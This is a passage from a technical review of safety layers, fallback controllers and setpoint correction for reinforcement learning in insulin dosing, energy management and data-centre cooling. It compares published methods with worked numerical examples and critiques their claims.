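Suppose glucose is falling faster than the last two readings suggest, and all 30 trajectories cross the lower limit. The coefficient is 130/112.517 × (130/135)², or about 1.07. The limiter would therefore raise the dose to 0.107 units a minute while glucose is falling. After midnight, the same readings would give 0.064 units a minute.

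| | Phan and colleagues | Huang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Who sets the limit | Designers choose 4 mmol/L; patient equations determine which doses respect it | Designers choose 54 or 70 mg/dL; a learned forecast determines which doses respect it |
| What replaces a rejected dose | No insulin | The first dose of the best safe trajectory, or a rescaled dose if there is none |
| How long the fallback stays in charge | Until the learned controller passes ten simulated steps | Five minutes, until the next decision |

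### How a cautious switch wastes a good controller

Every unnecessary switch to a stopped pump lets glucose rise. Miller and colleagues measure unnecessary switching in simulated vehicles by how often the untrusted controller is in charge. Some of these switches happen because the recoverable region is built around one backup controller, as in their three-state example in the first section. Uncertainty about the vehicle's position causes more, because the standard method computes every state the vehicle might reach and switches if any of them is unacceptable. In adaptive cruise control, this method used the untrusted controller only 19.5% of the time over 100 random scenarios.

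Miller and colleagues instead train the switch itself by reinforcement learning. It earns a reward of 1 for each step with the untrusted controller and receives a penalty for entering an unsafe state:

$$
p=-\frac{r_{\max}}{\gamma^{n}(1-\gamma)}
$$

Here *r_max* is the largest reward for one step and *n* is the maximum number of steps. With the paper's values for cruise control, γ = 0.995 and *n* = 150, the penalty is about −424. After discounting, using the untrusted controller forever adds 200 to the total reward and a violation at step 150 subtracts 200, so no amount of use can make up for a violation.

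In cruise control, the trained switch used the untrusted controller 65.3% of the time, and neither method had a safety violation. With simulated aircraft, the trained switch used it 89.0% of the time, compared with 48.1% for the other method. In a task with an added obstacle, however, the trained switch used it less often than the other method did, at 52.5% compared with 77.9%.

The mathematical guarantee covers only a switch that maximises the reward exactly, which a trained network may not do. The evidence that these networks are safe therefore comes from tests, and 100 scenarios without a violation are still compatible with a failure rate of up to about 3%. Using the untrusted controller more does not always improve the driving. A switch rewarded for keeping the car close to its target position used that controller only 5.6% of the time.

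When the risk is low glucose, switching off the pump avoids the first kind of waste. In the equations of Phan and colleagues, less insulin never makes glucose lower, so if a stopped pump cannot prevent a low, no other setting can. Their switch is still wasteful in another way, because it rejects the whole dose even when part of it would be safe. In the afternoon example, 0.1 units lowers the minimum glucose from 4.1 to 3.9 mmol/L. Because the equations are linear, half that dose would keep the minimum at 4.0 or above, within the limit.

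## Replacing unsafe actions during training in energy management

A controller that learns while it runs the equipment proposes many unsafe actions. When the gate rejects one, the equipment responds to the fallback's action instead, which changes what the controller can learn from its own choice. In insulin dosing, Phan and colleagues handled this by simulating each rejected dose for one step. *Safe reinforcement learning for multi-energy management systems with known constraint functions* (Ceusters, Ramirez Camargo and colleagues, 2022) proposes two methods that do not use such a simulation, SafeFallback and GiveSafe. They differ in what happens after a rejection and in what the learner stores about it.

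### The simulated site and its heat balance

The simulated site has a gas boiler (up to 2 MW of heat), a heat pump (1 MW), a hot-water store and a battery. It also has a combined heat and power (CHP) unit, which burns gas to produce up to 1 MW of heat and 0.8 MW of electricity. A wind turbine and solar panels supply more electricity. Every 15 minutes, the learned controller chooses setpoints for the boiler, heat pump, CHP unit, store and battery. It uses the TD3 algorithm, as the formaldehyde agents do.

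The site's grid connection has no limit in the simulation, so the electricity supply always balances. Heat has to come from the site itself, and the safety model requires production to match demand within a tolerance:

$$
\left|Q_{\text{boiler}}+Q_{\text{heat pump}}+Q_{\text{CHP}}+Q_{\text{store}}-Q_{\text{demand}}\right|\le Q_{\text{tol}}
$$

The tolerance is 15% of demand, which the researchers acknowledge is relatively high. With a demand of 1 MW, total production may lie between 0.85 and 1.15 MW. Because the limit applies to the total, the allowed interval for any one setpoint depends on the others. If the CHP unit supplies 0.6 MW and only the boiler is running alongside it, the boiler may supply 0.25 to 0.55 MW.

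To apply this test, the gate has to predict how much heat each setpoint will produce. The researchers trained a random forest regression model, a standard machine-learning method, on past data to make these predictions. They call the constraints "hard" because the gate enforces them at every step, but how accurately it enforces them depends on how accurately it predicts the heat.

The reward combines energy cost and comfort:

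$$
r=-\left(\frac{\text{cost in euros}}{10}+\frac{\text{heat mismatch in watts}}{500{,}000}\right)
$$

A shortfall of 100 kW lowers the reward by 0.2, as much as an extra cost of 2 euros. Over 15 minutes, 100 kW is 25 kWh, so the learner gets a higher reward by not supplying heat that costs more than 8 cents per kWh, as long as it stays within the tolerance.

### SafeFallback and GiveSafe

SafeFallback replaces a rejected proposal with the action of a simple policy that the designers supply in advance:

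1. The learner observes the state and proposes an action.
2. If the proposal passes the heat-balance test, the site carries it out. Otherwise, the site carries out the fallback policy's action.
3. The learner stores the action that ran, the reward and the next state.
4. After a rejection, the learner also stores its own proposal, with the same next state and the same reward minus a penalty of 1.

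The fallback policy is a priority rule in which the CHP unit covers demand up to 1 MW and the boiler covers the rest. If demand is below 0.5 MW, the CHP unit's minimum output, the boiler covers all of it.

*When RL and Control meet* (Nowé, 2025), a set of slides by one of the paper's co-authors, describes a similar, earlier project that ran from 2009 to 2013. In it, a conventional controller overruled potentially unsafe proposals while the learner gradually improved.

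GiveSafe needs no fallback policy. When a proposed action fails the test, it isn't applied to the site. The learner stores the proposal with a penalty and an unchanged state, then proposes again until an action passes. The penalty is 50, or 40 if the proposed CHP setpoint is above 0.5, presumably to steer the learner towards using that unit. The paper's pseudo-code stores −50 as the reward, which makes sense. The text instead subtracts the penalty from the reward, which would turn it into a bonus because the paper defines the penalty as −50.

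GiveSafe also has no limit on the number of attempts. With random proposals, a decision took 2.3 seconds on average and 52 seconds at worst, compared with 0.04 seconds on average for SafeFallback. GiveSafe is therefore fast enough for a decision every 15 minutes, but not for a car that decides twice a second. A trained network without added noise would propose the same action whenever it is in the same state, so it could repeat a rejected proposal forever.

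### How a replacement can mislead the learner

As an invented example, suppose demand is 1 MW for three steps, and a learner stores each of its proposals with the reward that follows. The fallback runs the CHP unit at 1 MW and gets a reward of −7.0, because the electricity the unit generates offsets part of the gas cost. The boiler generates no electricity and gets a reward of −7.5 when it supplies 0.9 MW.

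| Step | Proposal | What runs | Reward | Naive record | SafeFallback's records |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Boiler at 0.3 MW | CHP at 1 MW | −7.0 | Boiler 0.3: −7.0 | CHP 1: −7.0; boiler 0.3: −8.0 |
| 2 | Boiler at 0.9 MW | Boiler at 0.9 MW | −7.5 | Boiler 0.9: −7.5 | Boiler 0.9: −7.5 |
| 3 | Everything off | CHP at 1 MW | −7.0 | Everything off: −7.0 | CHP 1: −7.0; everything off: −8.0 |

The naive record pairs the learner's proposed action with the reward earned by the fallback, so switching everything off looks better than heating the site with the boiler. The learner will therefore keep proposing actions that the gate rejects, and removing the gate later would leave the site without heat.

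SafeFallback credits the CHP action with the reward it earned and gives the rejected proposals a lower one. The CHP action now ranks above them, but only because the penalty is large enough. If an allowed boiler setting had earned −8.5, the learner would still prefer "everything off" at −8.0. The stored next state also comes from the fallback's action. This is accurate for a learner that will always work behind the gate, where proposing "everything off" does lead to a warm site. However, the learner gets no information about what the proposal would have done on its own.

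GiveSafe records a separate reward for each rejected proposal, so it doesn't mix up the two actions. In step 1, it would store "boiler at 0.3 MW" with a reward of −50, and the controller would then propose another action.

This method needs a much larger penalty because the learner counts each rejected attempt as a step and discounts what comes later, even though no time passes on the site. Suppose every quarter-hour of operation costs 7.5 and γ is 0.95, the value the researchers used for GiveSafe. The discounted cost of running the site forever is then 7.5/0.05 = 150. With a penalty of 1, an infeasible proposal followed by normal operation costs only 1 + 0.95 × 150 = 143.5, so the learner would do better by delaying a feasible action. With a penalty of 50, the same sequence costs 192.5, which is more than operating normally from the start.

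The choice of learning algorithm matters too. In *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, Langlois and Everitt (2021) found that some common algorithms ignore such modifications completely, while others avoid, to varying degrees, the ones that lower their reward. SafeFallback suits TD3, which can learn from actions that its current policy did not choose. Some other algorithms, including the usual form of PPO, learn only from the current policy's actions, so the fallback's actions would not fit directly into their training data.

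### Results with and without the gate

Ceusters and colleagues trained each learner on 15 simulated years, tested it on one week, and averaged the results over five runs. Utility is relative to ungated learning after training, and higher is better. The mismatch is the difference between heat production and demand over the week, as a share of total demand.

| Method | Utility before training | Utility after | Mismatch before | Mismatch after |
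|---|---|---|---|---|
| No gate | 35.5% | 100% | 146.0% | 21.0% |
| SafeFallback | 94.6% | 102.9% | 7.0% | 10.1% |
| GiveSafe | 82.8% | 98.2% | 15.0% | 10.0% |

SafeFallback helped most at the start of training, when a learner without the safety check acts at random and overheats the site. That learner needed about two years and five months of simulated experience to reach the utility that SafeFallback had before any training. The final differences are small, and some of SafeFallback's final advantage could come from the learning settings, which the researchers tuned separately for each learner. For example, the SafeFallback learner updated its network at every step, while the learner without the check updated in blocks every 2,000 steps.

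With SafeFallback, training increased the mismatch from 7.0% to 10.1% because the reward encourages the learner to save money by supplying slightly too little heat.

Ceusters and colleagues write that the mismatch of both methods never exceeded 15% in training, "proving the hard-constraint satisfaction". A weekly total cannot prove this, because it can stay below 15% while single quarter-hours exceed the limit.

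*An adaptive safety layer with hard constraints for safe reinforcement learning* (Ceusters, Putratama and colleagues, 2023), the follow-up paper, also tests the fallback policy alone. Without any learning, this simple rule reached 97.2% of the utility of ungated learning on this site, with a mismatch of only 6.3%. Before training, SafeFallback with random proposals did worse than the fallback alone, because some proposals that passed the gate were expensive. After ten simulated years, SafeFallback's weekly penalty was about 5% smaller than that of the fallback alone, but its mismatch was higher, at 9.9%.

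### Correcting small errors and replacing large ones

The 2023 paper identifies two weaknesses in SafeFallback. It learns little from a given amount of experience, and the other methods with a safety check overtook it after about 5,000 steps, or seven weeks. One likely reason is that a rejection discards the whole proposal. Even if four of the five setpoints were good, the learner gets experience only of the fallback action, which uses just the CHP unit and the boiler.

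SafeFallback also can't handle an equality constraint, such as heat production that must match demand exactly. If demand were 1 MW, a learner choosing from a continuous range would almost never choose exactly 1 MW, so SafeFallback would reject nearly every action. This is why the first paper needed a tolerance.

The existing method OptLayer solves both problems by projection. It can turn a total of 0.97 MW into exactly 1 MW while changing the setpoints as little as possible. (The data-centre systems in the next section also use nearest-safe corrections.) But the nearest allowed action to a very bad proposal may still be a poor choice. If an untrained learner proposes random outputs for every machine, OptLayer tends to leave all of them running at once.

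OptLayerPolicy, the new method, combines projection with replacement. It measures how far the proposal *ã* is from the nearest allowed action:

$$
d=\min_{a\ \text{allowed}}\ \tfrac{1}{2}\lVert a-\tilde a\rVert^2
$$

The site carries out the corrected action if *d* is below a threshold and uses the fallback policy if *d* is above it. The learner stores its experience as in SafeFallback, with a penalty of 1 for the original proposal whenever the method changed it.

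| Method | Utility before training | Utility after | Mismatch after | Seconds per decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SafeFallback | 95.3% | 102.8% | 9.9% | 0.06 |
| OptLayer | 86.1% | 103.4% | 6.1% | 0.29 |
| OptLayerPolicy | 92.4% | 103.2% | 6.2% | 0.26 |
| GreyOptLayerPolicy | 92.2% | 104.9% | 6.5% | 1.94 |

OptLayerPolicy helps an untrained learner but makes almost no difference by the end of training, when proposals rarely need a large correction. All the projection methods have a mismatch close to the minimum of about 5%, which the researchers attribute to the simulation's lack of low-level controllers to correct small errors between decisions.

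### A safety model that learns

GreyOptLayerPolicy, in the last row, also improves the safety model as data comes in. Each constraint has a fixed part, which the designers supply, and a learned correction:

$$
c(s,a)=\bar c(s,a)+\hat c(s,a)
$$

Suppose the fixed formula predicts 0.60 MW from the heat pump, but the measured output is 0.56 MW. A small neural network corrects the formula by learning to subtract the 0.04 MW difference. Ceusters and colleagues retrained two such networks weekly in the first month and monthly after that. The average prediction error fell from 3.64% to 1.14% of the output range for the heat pump, and from 4.18% to 2.21% for the hot-water store.

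Better predictions made the site cheaper to run but no safer, and the mismatch was slightly higher than with the fixed model. The researchers explain that producing heat costs money, so the learner cuts production to the limit and exploits any remaining error in the constraints. With the less accurate model, the gate wrongly penalised more proposals, which pushed the learner towards more cautious actions. The algorithm starts using each retrained network without first checking that it predicts better than the old one. Feng and colleagues' adaptive limits for driving, by contrast, come with a bound on the chance that an update is wrong.

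### Four real household installations

Ruddick, Ceusters and colleagues tested OptLayerPolicy on four reproductions of a household electrical system in *Real-world validation of safe reinforcement learning, model predictive control* (2024). Each had a real battery and solar panels, and used electric heaters to imitate the household's consumption and an electric car. The learning controllers were first trained to imitate a simple rule-based controller, then continued to learn during the test. They chose power setpoints for the battery and the car charger every 15 minutes, and the safety layer checked these setpoints every five seconds. The main limit was 9.2 kW of power exchanged with the grid.

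Over 48 days, electricity cost 216 euros with the learned controllers and 172 to 173 euros with each of three alternatives: simple rules, decision trees optimised in simulation, and model predictive control. The learned controllers had only 12 days in each house, so the test is weak evidence of how they would perform after longer training, but it shows what happens when the safety model is wrong.

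The first error was that the formula limited useful power instead of apparent power. A circuit breaker responds to current, which depends on apparent power, and apparent power is higher than useful power when a device also draws reactive power. In these houses, 9.2 kVA of apparent power corresponded to about 8.7 kW of useful power. The original formula would therefore allow a house to draw 9 kW, even though its apparent power was about 9.5 kVA. One house's main breaker tripped, and the researchers corrected the formula halfway through the experiment.

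The second error was in the battery model. Some batteries delivered less power than expected at a low charge, and one could not restart below 10% charge until it had recharged. Suppose the house and car draw 10 kW, and the safety layer's model predicts 1 kW from the battery. If the battery delivers nothing, the grid has to supply 10 kW instead of 9, which exceeds the limit even though the setpoints passed the check. In total, the learned controllers drew 594 Wh above the limit, compared with 408 Wh for the simple rules, 296 Wh for model predictive control and 27 Wh for the decision trees. All four had the same safety layer, so the decision trees did better because they proposed less risky setpoints.

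Another problem with the printed formula for the correction is that it adds the changes to the battery and the charger before squaring them, so raising one by 2 kW and lowering the other by 2 kW counts as no change. The formula should square each change separately. If the software contained the same mistake, the layer could have made large corrections even when smaller ones would have been enough.

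The fallback let the battery cover the house's own consumption, then ran the safety layer again to find how fast the car could charge, because charging at full power could have tripped the breaker.

### Checking the temperature instead of the action

A factory heating network in Darmstadt uses a simpler trigger for its fallback. *The Challenges of Using Reinforcement Learning for Controlling Industrial Energy Systems* (Lademann, Vincent and colleagues, 2026) describes a learned controller for two CHP units, a boiler and a heat store. When the factory is in production, the temperature in the middle of a buffer tank has to stay between 45 and 85 °C. If it leaves this range, the existing rule-based controller takes over, and the learned controller resumes once the temperature is back inside.

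This check tests only the plant's state, not the action the controller proposes. Suppose the buffer is at 84.5 °C and the controller proposes running every heater. A check on the action would predict, say, 86 °C and reject the proposal. The state check allows it and intervenes only after the temperature has passed 85 °C, when heat already in the pipes may raise it further. The state check can also reject good proposals. At 44 °C, it overrides the controller even when the controller is proposing the heating the tank needs.

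A designer can use the state check to prevent violations by leaving a margin below the limit. If the buffer can warm by 1 °C between checks and another 2 °C after the fallback takes over, switching at 82 °C keeps it below 85 °C. The cruder switch of Phan and colleagues uses the same kind of margin. Their design also sets a stricter condition for handing control back, which would prevent rapid switching around 85 °C here.

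A state check is useful because it does not need to predict what an action will do. In the household test, the safety layer relied on power that the battery did not deliver. A check on the measured current would have detected the overload, but only after it had begun. The two checks can be used together, and the factory uses an action check for one rule. A mask prevents the learner from switching off a CHP unit during its first three hours of running, because frequent starts wear it out.

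The state check doesn't create the credit problem here, because the controller learned in simulation, where its reward included a penalty for ending an episode early. It no longer learns in the factory, so the fallback's successes cannot enter its training data. The controller's test results do include those successes, because they cover the periods when the fallback was in charge.

| | Rules, simulation (90 days) | Learned, simulation | Rules, factory (3 days) | Learned, factory |
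|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operating cost (cents per kWh) | 8.8 | 7.2 | 8.3 | 8.6 |
| Shortfall below target temperature (°C) | 1.1 | 0.9 | 1.1 | 3.5 |

The learned controller was cheaper in simulation but slightly more expensive in the factory, where it also let the temperature fall further below its target. Three days are too few for a firm comparison, especially since the two factory runs started from different conditions. Lademann and colleagues conclude that the controller ran stably, but they do not report how often the fallback took over, so it is unclear how much of that stability came from the learned controller. *Supplementary Material Real-World Benchmarking of Control Strategies in an Industrial Energy System*, the data release for the experiments, contains monitoring records at 60-second intervals. If they include the buffer temperature, they would show how many minutes it spent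 outside the permitted range.

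## Correcting unsafe setpoints in data-centre cooling

The data-centre methods below correct every unsafe proposal by projection, which moves it to the nearest allowed value. OptLayerPolicy, described in the previous section, uses projection only for small errors.

Servers turn almost all their electricity into heat. Cooling units blow cold air into the aisles in front of the servers and remove the hot air behind them. A controller can save energy by supplying warmer air or less air, but servers that get too hot may shut down.

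### Deriving the smallest correction

Dalal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018), in *Safe Exploration in Continuous Action Spaces*, place a "safety layer" after the learned controller. Its safety model predicts a reading, such as an aisle temperature, one step ahead:

$$
c(s,a)\approx \bar c(s)+g(s)^{\top}a
$$

Here *c̄(s)* is the present reading and *a* is the list of setpoints. The list *g(s)* gives the change in the reading for each unit of each setpoint, and a small neural network computes it from the state. If *C* is the limit and *ã* the proposal, the layer looks for the nearest action that respects the limit:

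$$
\min_a \tfrac12\lVert a-\tilde a\rVert^2 \quad\text{subject to}\quad \bar c(s)+g(s)^{\top}a\le C
$$

With a single limit, the solution takes three steps:

1. If the proposal respects the limit, it stays as it is. Otherwise, the nearest allowed action lies on the boundary, where the predicted reading equals *C*.
2. The shortest path to the boundary runs along *g*, because a move at right angles to *g* changes the setpoints without changing the prediction. The answer therefore has the form *a* = *ã* − λ*g* for some number λ.
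3. Putting this into the boundary equation gives *c̄* + *g*ᵀ*ã* − λ*g*ᵀ*g* = *C*, which determines λ.

Both cases fit into one formula:

$$
a^*=\tilde a-\lambda g,\qquad \lambda=\max\left(0,\ \frac{\bar c+g^{\top}\tilde a-C}{g^{\top}g}\right)
$$

The numerator of the fraction is the predicted excess over the limit. The calculation takes almost no time because it is only a few multiplications.

### Correction and rejection side by side

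Suppose an aisle is at 24 °C, its limit is 25 °C, and the supply air is at 18 °C. Each degree added to the supply setpoint raises the next aisle reading by 0.5 °C. The learned controller proposes a setpoint of 21 °C, an increase of 3 °C, and the model predicts an aisle reading of 25.5 °C. The formula gives λ = 0.5/0.25 = 2, which reduces the increase to 3 − 2 × 0.5 = 2 °C. The cooling units receive a setpoint of 20 °C, the upper edge of the allowed interval, and the predicted reading is 25 °C.

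A gate with a fixed fallback of 16 °C would treat the same proposals differently:

| Proposed setpoint (°C) | Predicted reading (°C) | Setpoint after correction | Setpoint after rejection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 19 | 24.5 | 19 | 19 |
| 20.1 | 25.05 | 20 | 16 |
| 21 | 25.5 | 20 | 16 |
| 26 | 28 | 20 | 16 |

After a rejection, the predicted reading is 23 °C, two degrees cooler than necessary, which wastes energy when the proposal was 20.1 °C. Rejection is easier to justify when the proposal was 26 °C, because a controller that far off may be reacting to a broken sensor, and correcting the proposal would still supply the warmest air the model allows.

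Correction also needs an allowed value to move to. If the aisle were already at 27 °C, the formula would give a supply air temperature of 14 °C. Cooling units that cannot go below 15 °C could not deliver it, so the system would need a fallback.

### What counts as the smallest change

With two setpoints, the correction depends on the units used. Suppose the controller can also raise the fan speed, and each percentage point lowers the reading by 0.05 °C. To remove the same excess of 0.5 °C, the formula lowers the temperature setpoint by 0.99 °C and raises the fan speed by 0.1 points. If the software counts fan speed in steps of ten points, the formula instead lowers the temperature setpoint by 0.5 °C and raises the fan speed by 5 points. Each correction is the smallest in its own units, but the formula doesn't account for energy use. Fan power rises with the cube of speed, so going from 60%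 to 65% takes about 27% more power.

Several limits cause a more serious problem. Dalal and colleagues calculate λ separately for each limit and apply only the correction with the largest λ. This can fail even when no more than one limit is active at the solution, the case in which they present it as exact. The example shows this if we add a second sensor that now reads 23.2 °C and rises by one degree for each degree of supply air. The proposal of 21 °C would take it to 26.2 °C. Its λ is 1.2, less than the first sensor's 2, so the formula again chooses 20 °C, and the second sensor reaches 25.2 °C, above its limit. The right answer is 19.8 °C, where only the second limit is active. The published proof does not account for limits that the proposal breaks but that are inactive at the solution. A general solver for such problems avoids the error but needs more computation.

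### The tests of the safety layer

Dalal and colleagues tested the layer on four simulated tasks that involved keeping a ball inside a line or a cube, or steering a spaceship between walls. None of the tasks simulated a data centre. With the layer, the learner never broke a limit in ten training runs per task. Learners that were only penalised for getting near the walls kept breaking the limits at every penalty distance the researchers tried.

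The layer accounts for only one step ahead, and a moving object cannot stop at once, so the researchers set the limits a little short of the walls. For the ball, corrections began a tenth of the enclosure's width from the walls. The researchers also assume that a real plant has a cautious backup policy that takes over at the plant's limits, and they describe fewer takeovers as one benefit of the correction.

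Before training, the model had to learn *g* from 1,000 episodes of random actions per task. Each episode ended when time ran out or the object broke a limit. The count of zero violations excludes these episodes. Few operators would use random commands to control cooling in a hall full of servers just to collect such data.

The formula also has no term for changes that the setpoint doesn't cause. If *a* is the change in the setpoint, as in the example, the formula always predicts no change when the setpoint stays the same. But the air warms up when the servers get busier, whatever the setpoint.

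### A thermal model fitted to safe data

*Toward Physics-Guided Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning for Green Data Center Cooling Control* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) deals with both problems by using the physics of the hall. (This is a different team from the Wang and colleagues who surveyed safety filters.) Their system, Safari, describes the temperature *T* of the hot zone with an energy balance:

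$$
\frac{dT}{dt}=\frac{f}{\rho V}\,(T_{\text{in}}-T)+\frac{Q}{\alpha V}
$$

The first term is the cooling from supply air at temperature *T_in* and airflow *f*, and the second is the heating from the servers' power *Q*. *V* is the volume of the hall and ρ the density of air. Only the constant α has to come from data. Once the temperature has settled, the equation reduces to

$$
T=T_{\text{in}}+\frac{\rho\,Q}{\alpha f}
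$$

Wang and colleagues fit α to records from the existing controller, which kept the hall safe. In an invented example, one record has supply air at 18 °C, an airflow of 10 kg/s, 100 kW of server power and a hall at 28 °C. The air warms by 10 °C, so ρ/α is 1 in these units. At half the airflow, the air would warm by 20 °C and the hall would reach 38 °C. The model can predict this without any record above 28 °C because the energy balance is the same in a hot hall as in a cool one.

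A general-purpose neural network has no such equation. The researchers trained one for comparison, and its average error was below 0.5 °C when the training data included random actions and unsafe temperatures, but its errors were much larger when it was trained on safe records alone. The best version of the physical model, also trained on safe records alone, had an average error below 0.9 °C on test data that included unsafe states.

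The model is not linear in the airflow, so the short formula does not apply. The best version instead searches a grid of setpoints for the allowed pair of air temperature and airflow nearest to the proposal, which takes at most 0.2 seconds. In the invented hall, a proposal of 20 °C and 8 kg/s would bring the temperature to 32.5 °C, above the researchers' limit of 32 °C. The nearest allowed pair is about 19.85 °C and 8.23 kg/s. The fallback the researchers used for comparison sets the coldest air (10 °C) and the strongest airflow (15 kg/s), which would cool the hall to 16.7 °C.

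The learner also trains to imitate the existing controller before taking control. In a test without correction, this prevented violations for three days, until the learner began to explore.

### Results in simulated data centres

The researchers ran 50 days of training in EnergyPlus, an established building simulator, for one hall cooled by chilled water and another cooled directly by refrigerant. "Reward penalty" in the table is a learner whose setpoints are not checked. Its only safeguard is a loss of reward when the hall leaves a desirable temperature range. The counts are relative to that learner and follow from the ratios in the paper. A quarter of the violations were larger than the size given.

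| Method | Violations, chilled water | Size (°C) | Violations, refrigerant | Size (°C) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward penalty | 100% | 14.5 | 100% | 9.1 |
| Fallback after a violation | about 70% | 7.6 | 64% | 8.0 |
| Correction, linear model | about 100% | 2.3 | 112% | 2.7 |
| Correction, settled temperature | about 90% | 1.5 | 138% | 2.4 |
| Correction, changing temperature | 1% | 0.8 | 5.5% | 1.0 |

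The claim that Safari reduces violations by 94.5 to 99% comes from the last row. With Safari, the chilled-water hall had five violations in 50 days.

The table is not a fair test of rejection, because its fallback starts only once the hall is already too hot. The researchers cite Phan and colleagues' insulin controller as an example of rejection, but that controller checks each action before carrying it out.

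In a year of testing after training, Safari used 22.7 to 26.6% less power than EnergyPlus's built-in controller, counting servers and cooling together. The saving comes from the learned controller, not the correction. In a further simulation with server loads recorded in a real data centre, the learned controller with a reward penalty but no correction used 79.5 kW, the most cautious version of Safari used 82.2 kW, and the built-in controller used 110.7 kW. The correction raised power use by about 3% and cut violations from 3,446 to 18.

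The built-in controller is also a weak baseline. According to the journal version, *Green Data Center Cooling Control via Physics-Guided Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Cao and colleagues, 2022), its only goal is to hold the temperature at its target, which it does by adjusting the supply temperature. Safari also adjusts the airflow, so some of the saving may come from the extra control rather than from learning.

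### When the thermal model is wrong

Correcting an unsafe setpoint puts the predicted temperature exactly on the limit, so the hall will exceed the limit whenever the model underestimates the temperature. If the model errs equally often in both directions, about half of the corrected setpoints will overheat the hall slightly. A fallback setpoint that keeps the predicted temperature well below the limit wastes energy but leaves room for error.

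In simulations of the refrigerant-cooled hall, correcting setpoints with the linear model or the settled-temperature model led to more violations than no correction, although the violations were much smaller. The settled-temperature model assumes that the hall reaches its final temperature within each 15-minute control period, and the researchers found this assumption weaker for refrigerant cooling. The better version follows the temperature as it changes, but it predicts the average over the period to make up for the cooling equipment's delay. A setpoint that lets the hall warm steadily from 29 to 33 °C could therefore pass, because the average is 31 °C.

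Server load is another source of error. In the invented hall, the corrected setpoints hold the temperature at 32 °C with 100 kW of server power. If the load rises to 110 kW before the next decision, the temperature will rise towards 33.2 °C. The most cautious version of Safari therefore assumes the steepest rise in load in past records. With the recorded loads, this reduced the violations from 42 to 18. A steeper rise than any in the records could still overheat the hall, and the researchers took their worst case from only four days of data.

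All these versions treat the hall as having one temperature. The journal version adds a model of hot and cold spots, built from detailed airflow simulations. The model's average errors are about 0.5 °C. In a simulated hall with 299 servers, the journal version used 14% less power than a standard feedback controller.

Wang and colleagues concede that they cannot guarantee zero violations, because the temperature depends on unpredictable loads. They suggest measuring the temperature frequently and using a standby cooling unit to blow cold air into the hot zone when it approaches the limit. The unit would handle errors that remain after the setpoint is corrected.

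### Google's controller in 2018

Evidence from working data centres is scarcer. *Artificial Intelligence for Energy Optimization in Data Centers* (2026), a review, finds that this evidence has not kept pace with the algorithms. In the best-known case, Google and its AI laboratory DeepMind introduced a system in 2016 that recommended cooling settings to operators. In August 2018, Gamble and Gao announced in *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* that a successor was controlling the cooling directly in several data centres.

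Every five minutes, the system sent readings from thousands of sensors to neural networks in the cloud, which predicted the energy use and temperatures that different actions would lead to. An action then had to pass several checks:

1. The system estimated its confidence in each possible action and dropped those with low confidence.
2. Software in the cloud compared the chosen action with limits that the data-centre operators had set.
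3. The control system at the site compared it with its own limits before carrying it out.

Confidence and safety are separate tests, because a network can be confident about an action that breaks a limit or unsure about a harmless one. Checking the setpoint against limits a second time, at the site, helps when the site's list of limits differs from the cloud's. For example, the cloud might allow chilled water at up to 12 °C when the site has lowered its limit to 10 °C during a pump repair. A setpoint of 11 °C would then pass in the cloud and fail at the site. Neither check helps if both lists contain the same mistake.

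If the AI system broke a safety constraint, control switched automatically to a neutral state. Operators could also exit AI control at any time, and control then passed gradually to the site's ordinary rules to avoid sudden changes. The company kept the system within a narrower operating range than the equipment allowed and accepted smaller savings as a result.

Gamble and Gao give an average saving of about 30%, up from 12% at launch nine months earlier. This is the reduction in energy used per unit of cooling compared with past performance, so the data centres' total electricity use did not necessarily fall by 30%. These are the company's own figures, published without the underlying data. The account also leaves out how often each check stopped an action and how often operators took back control.

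Critics faulted an earlier claim, that the 2016 recommendations had cut cooling energy by 40%, for lacking peer review and reproducibility (*Digital Twin-Based Cooling System Optimization for Data Center*, 2026). *Data center cooling using model-predictive control* (Lazic, Boutilier and colleagues, 2018) is a peer-reviewed study of cooling control at Google, but it cannot confirm the 30% because it concerns a different controller, which regulated a server floor after a few hours of exploration.

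### A production deployment without a described gate

*Data Center Cooling System Optimization Using Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Zhan, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) describes a controller used in a commercial data centre in China. The researchers trained it with offline reinforcement learning, which uses only past records and so involves no experiments on the equipment. Every five minutes, the controller set the fan speed and water-valve opening of up to 11 cooling units in each of two server rooms. Over more than 2,000 hours in 2024, the researchers observed no violation of the safety or operating limits, including the 25 °C limit for the cold aisles.

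The reported saving of 14 to 21% refers to the energy of the cooling units as a share of the servers' energy:

| Room | Standard control (May) | Learned, 4 units (May) | Learned, 6 units (September) | Learned, all units (autumn) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4.3–4.4% | 3.6–3.7% | 3.6% | 3.4% |
| B | 6.0% | 5.2% | 5.1% | 4.9% |

In room A, the drop from 4.3% to 3.4% equals about 1% of the servers' consumption. The largest savings come from full-control runs of 24 hours in room A and 55 hours in room B, which the researchers compared with two days of standard control about six months earlier. The four-unit runs are better matched because they took place within days of the standard ones, and they show savings of 14 to 18%.

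The figures leave out the chillers and pumps that supply the cold water. This could make the learned controller look better than it is, because it tended to slow the fans and open the water valves further. Zhan and colleagues found no noticeable change in pump frequency or water temperature when the controller took over, but they do not report the chillers' energy use.

Their main safeguard was a penalty in the reward. For each cold-aisle sensor with temperature *T* and limit *L*, the reward falls in proportion to

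$$
\ln\left(1+e^{\,T-L}\right)
$$

The penalty is 0.31 at one degree below the limit, 0.69 at the limit and 2.13 at two degrees above it. It discourages overheating but does not forbid it, and it applies only during training. Training also kept the controller's choices close to those in the records, which came from cautious standard control. The researchers inspected the trained controllers before connecting them, and the operator at first let them control only four units per room, while standard controllers ran the rest.

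During operation, the software filtered out faulty sensor data and averaged each command with the previous four. Averaging prevents sudden jumps but slows the response. If the controller raises its fan command from 50% to 80% after a jump in server load, the fans receive 56%, 62%, 68%, 74% and then 80% over 20 minutes. A gate in such a system should check the averaged value, since the equipment receives that value.

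The software sent its commands directly to the cooling units. Zhan and colleagues describe no gate, correction or automatic fallback in between, and they report no interventions by operators. The 2,000 hours without a violation are therefore evidence about this controller in these two rooms, and cannot show that checking setpoints works. If violations occur independently, that record is still compatible with a rate of about one a month. The researchers made the measurements themselves, and the work received funding from Global Data Solutions, which employs four of them.

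The researchers acknowledge that penalties may not be enough to ensure safety under special conditions. In their test installation of 22 servers, two other learning methods let the cold aisle exceed its temperature limit, but their own method did not.

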